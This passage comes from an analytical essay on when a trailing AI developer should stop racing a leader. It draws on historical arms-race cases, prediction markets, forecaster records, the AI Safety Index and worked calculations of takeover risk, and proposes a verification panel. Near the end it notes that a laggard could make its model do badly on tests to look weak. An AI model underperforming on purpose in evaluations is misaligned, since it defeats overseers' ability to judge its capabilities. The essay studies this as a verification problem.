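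The United States, which was ahead, stopped developing biological weapons, while the Soviet Union continued. The condition that the leader would know about a restart failed badly, but the United States lost little because its nuclear weapons would have deterred a biological attack regardless of which country had better biological weapons. The Soviet program did kill people in Sverdlovsk, where anthrax leaked from a military facility in 1979.

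### How much four cases can support

The trailing side stopped first in only two of these cases. One leader carried on and the other eventually followed. Two cases are too few to show whether leaders rarely or commonly follow a laggard's example. The chance of one leader following and the other carrying on would be 32 percent whether leaders in general followed one time in five or four times in five.

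The four cases are also not a fair sample. They are famous because the stakes were high and somebody documented the argument, while rivalries that faded quietly leave less to write about. Three of the cases involve the same two countries, which learned from experience. For example, when the United States agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, it also committed to staying ready to resume, so it would have been better prepared for another Soviet surprise.

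The records are also uneven. Historians can follow the American debates almost meeting by meeting, but for Soviet motives they often have to rely on memoirs, defectors and the few archives that Moscow has opened. The essay in the New York Review of Books deals with the American side of the hydrogen bomb decision because, by its own account, that is the side open to study. Historians also have no way to test York's alternative histories of the 1950s.

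Single cases are better at disproving rules than at proving them. The Soviet halt to nuclear testing in 1958 disproves the claim that a trailing power never stops first, and the Manhattan Project disproves the claim that a leader always relaxes once its rival is gone.

The comparison with AI is weakest on pausing for safety, the point that matters most to the forum argument. A hydrogen bomb does not escape from its makers, so nobody in 1950 proposed a pause to learn how to control one. The danger was that governments might use the bomb, and they could deter one another from doing so. None of these cases shows whether a leader would stop to make its own technology safer, or how much safer the extra time would make it. A secret nuclear test is also easier to detect than a secret training run, because the test shakes the ground and scatters debris that other countries can collect.

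## How the conditions could be assessed in advance

None of the rivals in those historical cases had an agreed way to judge in advance whether stopping made sense. AI developers could prepare one by turning each of the seven conditions into a question that somebody can answer with evidence. The conditions in their strict form require certainty, so the table below gives suggested limits instead.

| Question | Indicator | Who could supply it | Counts as met if | How it could mislead |
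|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the laggard still win? | Its estimated chance of finishing first, based on both developers' unreleased models and computing power | Evaluators with access to both | The top of the estimated range is below the laggard's limit | A new method or a stolen model could close the gap |
| Will the leader slow down enough to lose its place? | The leader's longest pause in the past two years | The leader's training records | The pause was less than half the gap | An accident could bring a much longer pause |
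| Would the laggard rather lose than see a takeover? | The gambles its directors would accept to avoid losing | The laggard's board or government, by secret ballot | Nearly all prefer a safe defeat to a takeover | New directors could think differently |
| Does the winner take everything? | Contests in which an older model defends a computer network against the newest one | Security agencies and independent laboratories | The older model nearly always loses, even with more chips and time to prepare | Superintelligence may behave differently, and a network is not a country |
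| Would the leader notice a restart? | Drills in which a test team secretly starts training runs | Inspectors at the laggard's data centres | Inspectors find nine in ten within two weeks | Drills cover only the sites the laggard has declared |
| Could the laggard catch up after a restart? | The time it would need with the chips it has | Evaluators with the laggard's chip records | It needs at least twice as long as the leader needs to notice and restart | The laggard may be adding chips |
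| Could a new approach upset the order? | The forecast chance of a breakthrough during the pause | Technical experts and forecasters | The chance is below the leader's limit, about 22% in the earlier example | Anyone who knows of a promising approach has reason to hide it |

The standard gamble, a method from economics, can help measure how the laggard feels about losing. Each director chooses between a certain, safe defeat and a gamble that ends in either victory or an AI takeover. If a director takes the gamble when the chance of victory is 60 percent but refuses it at 40 percent, losing safely is worth about half as much to that director as winning. This value is the L in the earlier calculations. The method's weakness is that directors have to judge an event they can barely imagine.

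Drills would need many repetitions. If inspectors found 18 of 20 secret runs, their true success rate could still be below 70 percent.

### Markets on which developer will lead

The laggard's chance of winning matters most, and people already bet on a similar question. In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 70 cents suggests a 70 percent chance. Polymarket, one of the two largest exchanges, runs a monthly market on which company's model will rank first on Arena, a leaderboard based on users' comparisons of models' answers.

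DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) lists the winners for 15 months. Google won every month from August 2025 to January 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won again in October. A prediction that the current leader would also win a later month would have been right 12 times out of 14 for the following month, 8 out of 12 for three months ahead, and 2 out of 9 for six months ahead. These figures are rough because the lead changed only twice, but they suggest that the current leader is a much better guide to the next month's winner than to the winner six months later.

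Traders have not clearly done better at long-range forecasts. Kubinec (2025) reports in *Prediction markets* that when the exchange Kalshi opened a market in November 2024 on which company would have the best model at the end of 2025, traders broadly agreed on OpenAI.

| Date of forecast | Month forecast | Traders' favourite | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | December 2025 | OpenAI | Google |
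| December 2025 | March 2026 | Google, 74% | Anthropic |
| December 2025 | June 2026 | Google, 65% | Anthropic |
| 13 October 2026 | October 2026 | Google, 70% | Google |

The October figure comes from *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026). Four forecasts are too few to tell whether the traders were careless, since a 74 percent favourite should lose about a quarter of the time. But they do show that a developer should not give up just because a market expects someone else to be ahead in six months.

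The traders were also betting on a narrow question. On 13 October they gave OpenAI less than a 1 percent chance, in the same month that it shared first place on Epoch AI's index. In August 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5 took the top spot on the leaderboard the market used, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, but Google won that month's bet. The likely reason is that the market, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?*, used scores without "style control", an adjustment for the length and formatting of answers.

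Markets on which company will develop artificial general intelligence first exist but are weaker. The Information found two on Manifold, where people bet play money, with Google DeepMind as the favourite. Nobody can check those traders' accuracy until the race is over.

### Reading a long shot's price

A trailing developer deciding whether to stop cares about small probabilities, which are hard to infer from prediction market prices. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, compared prices with outcomes for 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. More than a month before the outcome, prices tended to be too close to 50 percent, so long shots won less often than their prices implied.

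The size of the error depended on the subject. A 10-cent price more than a month before a market resolves would mean a chance of about 2 percent if AI markets behaved like Kalshi's political markets, and about 11 percent if they behaved like its entertainment markets. Le has no separate category for AI. Since the laggard in the earlier example should stop if its chance is below about 7 percent, the same price could support either stopping or continuing.

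Small markets deserve extra suspicion. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that markets generally beat poll-based models in American elections, but were less accurate on individual House districts, where few people traded. Kalshi's AI contracts for October 2026 drew less than $97,000 in total and covered only three named models, none of which won. The winner was also missing from Kalshi's list in July and September.

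Traders' opinion of Chinese developers has swung especially far. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, they put the chance of a Chinese model reaching first place above 40 percent, and by December they put it at about 2 percent. Some of that fall may reflect how little time was left. Still, a Chinese developer that relied on these prices could have reached opposite conclusions within a year.

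### Tournaments and structured expert judgement

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a tournament in which 421 participants made forecasts that were later scored. Their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly close. They expected the best model to score 40 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and it scored 40.7 percent. But they expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the figure was $30.4 billion.

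One question in that tournament depended partly on how a company would behave. Forecasters gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its own rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They mainly underestimated the models, but Epoch AI thinks some also overestimated the company's reluctance to report bad news.

Forecasters with excellent general records can do worse than specialists at predicting AI progress. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares superforecasters, chosen for their past accuracy, with experts in the field. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the experts gave a 25 percent chance to the result that occurred, while the superforecasters gave it 7.2 percent. Both groups underestimated progress.

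Structured expert judgement suits questions that a prediction market could not settle, such as how much a six-month pause would reduce takeover risk. Each expert privately gives a low, middle and high estimate, and also answers test questions whose answers the organisers know or soon will. If an expert gives ten ranges and says each is 90 percent likely to contain the true answer, about nine should contain it. If only four do, the expert is overconfident, and the organisers give that expert's other estimates less weight.

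The method identifies careless experts, but it depends on the test questions resembling the real one. Experts can practise on questions such as how many months a company will take to match a rival's score, but not on questions about superintelligence.

Experts and traders can also disagree widely on a simple question. In August 2026, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* reported that Kalshi traders gave Anthropic nearly a 60 percent chance of leading a coding leaderboard on 31 December. A panel of eight experts gave it 35 percent, slightly less than they gave OpenAI. If estimates differ this much four months before a published result, a trailing developer should use a range of probabilities instead of a single estimate.

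### What safety ratings predict

A laggard also needs to know whether the leader would use extra time well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known attempt to compare developers' safety practices. Seven experts reviewed evidence on nine companies, covering 37 indicators in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Out of a possible 4.3, Anthropic scored 2.66, OpenAI 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. Among the Chinese companies, Z.ai scored 0.88, Alibaba Cloud 0.87 and DeepSeek 0.47.

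The institute relied mainly on public information and could not verify what companies said about themselves. A low score may therefore mean poor practice or simply limited disclosure.

The index has a poor record of predicting whether a developer will keep a promise to pause when under pressure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) placed Anthropic among the top performers, but two months later the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its grade for safety frameworks then rose from C+ to B−, although one reviewer wrote that its retreat had undermined such frameworks "across the board". The grade also covers several other things, including how precisely a company describes its risks, so improvements there can outweigh a broken promise.

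Some evidence supports the index. The two companies with the highest scores in July were the two that held back advanced work later in the year. But they were also the two most capable developers, and OpenAI acted after its own security failures.

A company's past sacrifices are probably a better guide than its rating. Anthropic's six-week delay shows that it will wait about that long with rivals close behind, but one case is little evidence of whether it would wait a year.

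### Forecasting the leader's response

The trailing developer most needs to know how much its own decision would change the leader's. A prediction market could offer two contracts, one on whether the leader will pause if the trailing developer stops and one on whether the leader will pause if it keeps racing. The exchange would refund bets on the contract whose condition was not met.

The difference between the two prices could be badly misleading. Suppose neither developer responds to the other, but both respond to accidents. There is a 20 percent chance of a frightening accident, after which the leader has a 60 percent chance of pausing and the laggard a 50 percent chance of stopping. Without an accident, those chances are 10 and 5 percent. Accurate traders would still price a pause by the leader at 46 percent if the laggard stops and 16 percent if it races, because a laggard that stops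 has probably just seen an accident. A naive reader would mistake the difference of 30 percentage points for the laggard's effect on the leader, which is zero in this example.

Asking the leader's directors would avoid this problem but create another, since they gain by encouraging the laggard to stop. They could make their answer believable by signing a contract in advance that requires them to pause if inspectors confirm that the laggard has stopped, and to pay a large sum to a third party if they don't.

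### Two worked assessments

The following cases are illustrations, and every input is a guess. They use the earlier limit on the laggard's chance of winning. If winning is worth 1 and the leader's pause would remove a share s of the takeover risk Y, the limit becomes

p × s × Y/(1 − Y) × L/(1 − L),

where p is the extra chance that the leader pauses because the laggard stopped.

| Input (low, middle, high) | Second-placed US company | Chinese developer |
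|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning if it races | 15%, 25%, 40% | 0.1%, 2%, 10% |
| Extra chance that the leader pauses (p) | 5%, 15%, 30% | 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Share of takeover risk the pause removes (s) | 5%, 15%, 33% | 5%, 15%, 33% |
| Takeover risk (Y) | 10%, 25%, 50% | 10%, 25%, 50% |
| Value of losing safely (L) | 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 |

The Chinese developer has less influence in this example because the American companies would still be racing one another. It also minds losing more because the winner would be in another country. With every input at its middle value, the limit is 1.8 percent for the US company and 0.17 percent for the Chinese developer, so both should race. The next table shows how much each limit changes when one input goes from its low value to its high value.

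| Input changed | Limit for the US company | Limit for the Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Extra chance that the leader pauses | 0.6% to 3.5% | 0.03% to 0.67% |
| Share of risk removed | 0.6% to 3.9% | 0.06% to 0.37% |
| Takeover risk | 0.6% to 5.3% | 0.06% to 0.50% |
| Value of losing safely | 0.8% to 6.8% | 0.06% to 0.58% |

Changing only one input never makes stopping the better choice for the US company, because even its lowest chance of winning is 15 percent. Each of the five inputs has three values, which gives 243 combinations, and stopping is better in only 13 of them. In 12 of those 13, the company values losing safely 90 percent as much as winning, so the answer depends most on how much it trusts the leader.

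For the Chinese developer, the chance of winning matters most. Stopping is better in 46 of 81 combinations when that chance is 0.1 percent, in 7 of 81 when it is 2 percent, and in 1 of 81 when it is 10 percent. Some combinations are much more plausible than others, so these counts are not probabilities.

Even when the Chinese developer should stop, it gains very little by stopping. With a 0.1 percent chance of winning and middle values for the other inputs, stopping improves its expected result by 0.03 percent of the value of a win. A modest business selling second-best AI would be worth more than that, so assessors could first check whether the winner takes everything, which might settle the question before they estimate the other inputs.

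### What each error costs

The table uses the middle inputs to compare stopping by mistake with racing by mistake. In the first row, the laggard stops even though it had its middle chance of winning, and in the second it races even though it had no chance.

| | Second-placed US company | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|
| Laggard's loss if it stops by mistake | 5.2% of the value of a win | 0.8% |
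| Laggard's loss if it races by mistake | 0.4% | 0.08% |
| Fall in takeover risk if it stops | 0.56 percentage points | 0.19 percentage points |

A laggard loses more than ten times as much by stopping by mistake as by racing by mistake, so a self-interested one will demand strong evidence before it stops. But if a takeover would kill all eight billion people alive, 0.19 percentage points of takeover risk is equivalent to about 15 million expected deaths, and 0.56 points to about 45 million. An adviser who counted everybody equally would therefore often tell a laggard to stop even when racing was better for the laggard itself.

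That advice can be wrong if the trailing developer is the more careful one. The US company has a 25 percent chance of winning, so its exit would raise the overall danger if the takeover risk from the leader's AI were more than about 2.3 percentage points higher than the risk from its own. The Chinese developer has a 2 percent chance, so the difference would have to exceed 9 points. Nobody can convert the gap between two scores on the *AI Safety Index* into percentage points of takeover risk, let alone to within two points.

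Racing by mistake may also be easier to correct than stopping by mistake. A trailing developer that keeps racing can review the evidence next month and stop then, though the leader will have less time left to use. If it stops, it may lose the researchers and investors it would need to resume. This is a reason to set review dates and decide beforehand what evidence would lead to a stop.

### Who could judge

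Every developer gains if its rivals believe they cannot win, so someone other than a developer has to make the assessment. The existing candidates all have a stake or a weakness. METR has seen more of the companies' internal workings than most outsiders, but it needs their permission to get access and to publish. The Future of Life Institute campaigns against building superintelligence, and one of the 37 indicators in its index is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit it. Government institutes have expertise, but a Chinese developer would have little reason to trust an American or British one.

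The leading developer can bet in prediction markets too, and a company that spends billions on chips could easily move prices in a market with $97,000 of trading. Insiders may also trade. Kubinec describes a group suspected of doing so after it made more than $10,000 by correctly betting that OpenAI would release a model by a certain date. Google and Anthropic have built internal markets where staff bet play money on questions such as when a team will finish a project. A judge could ask to see those private forecasts, which the companies did not produce to impress a rival.

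One option is a three-person panel like those used in commercial arbitration. The leader and the laggard would each name one expert, and those two would choose a third from a country with no leading developer. The laggard would tell the panel in confidence its limit, the chance of winning below which it would stop racing. After examining both companies, the panel would tell the laggard only whether its chance was below that limit, so neither company would learn the other's methods.

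The panel could trust some evidence more than the rest. A laggard has no reason to deceive its own advisers about its prospects, and a leader that wants to look unbeatable has to complete tasks the panel chooses. It is much harder to check for the leader that a stopped laggard could not catch up, because the laggard gains by looking weak and can easily make its model do badly on a test. For that question, the panel should rely on counts of chips and staff, which are harder to understate than a test score.
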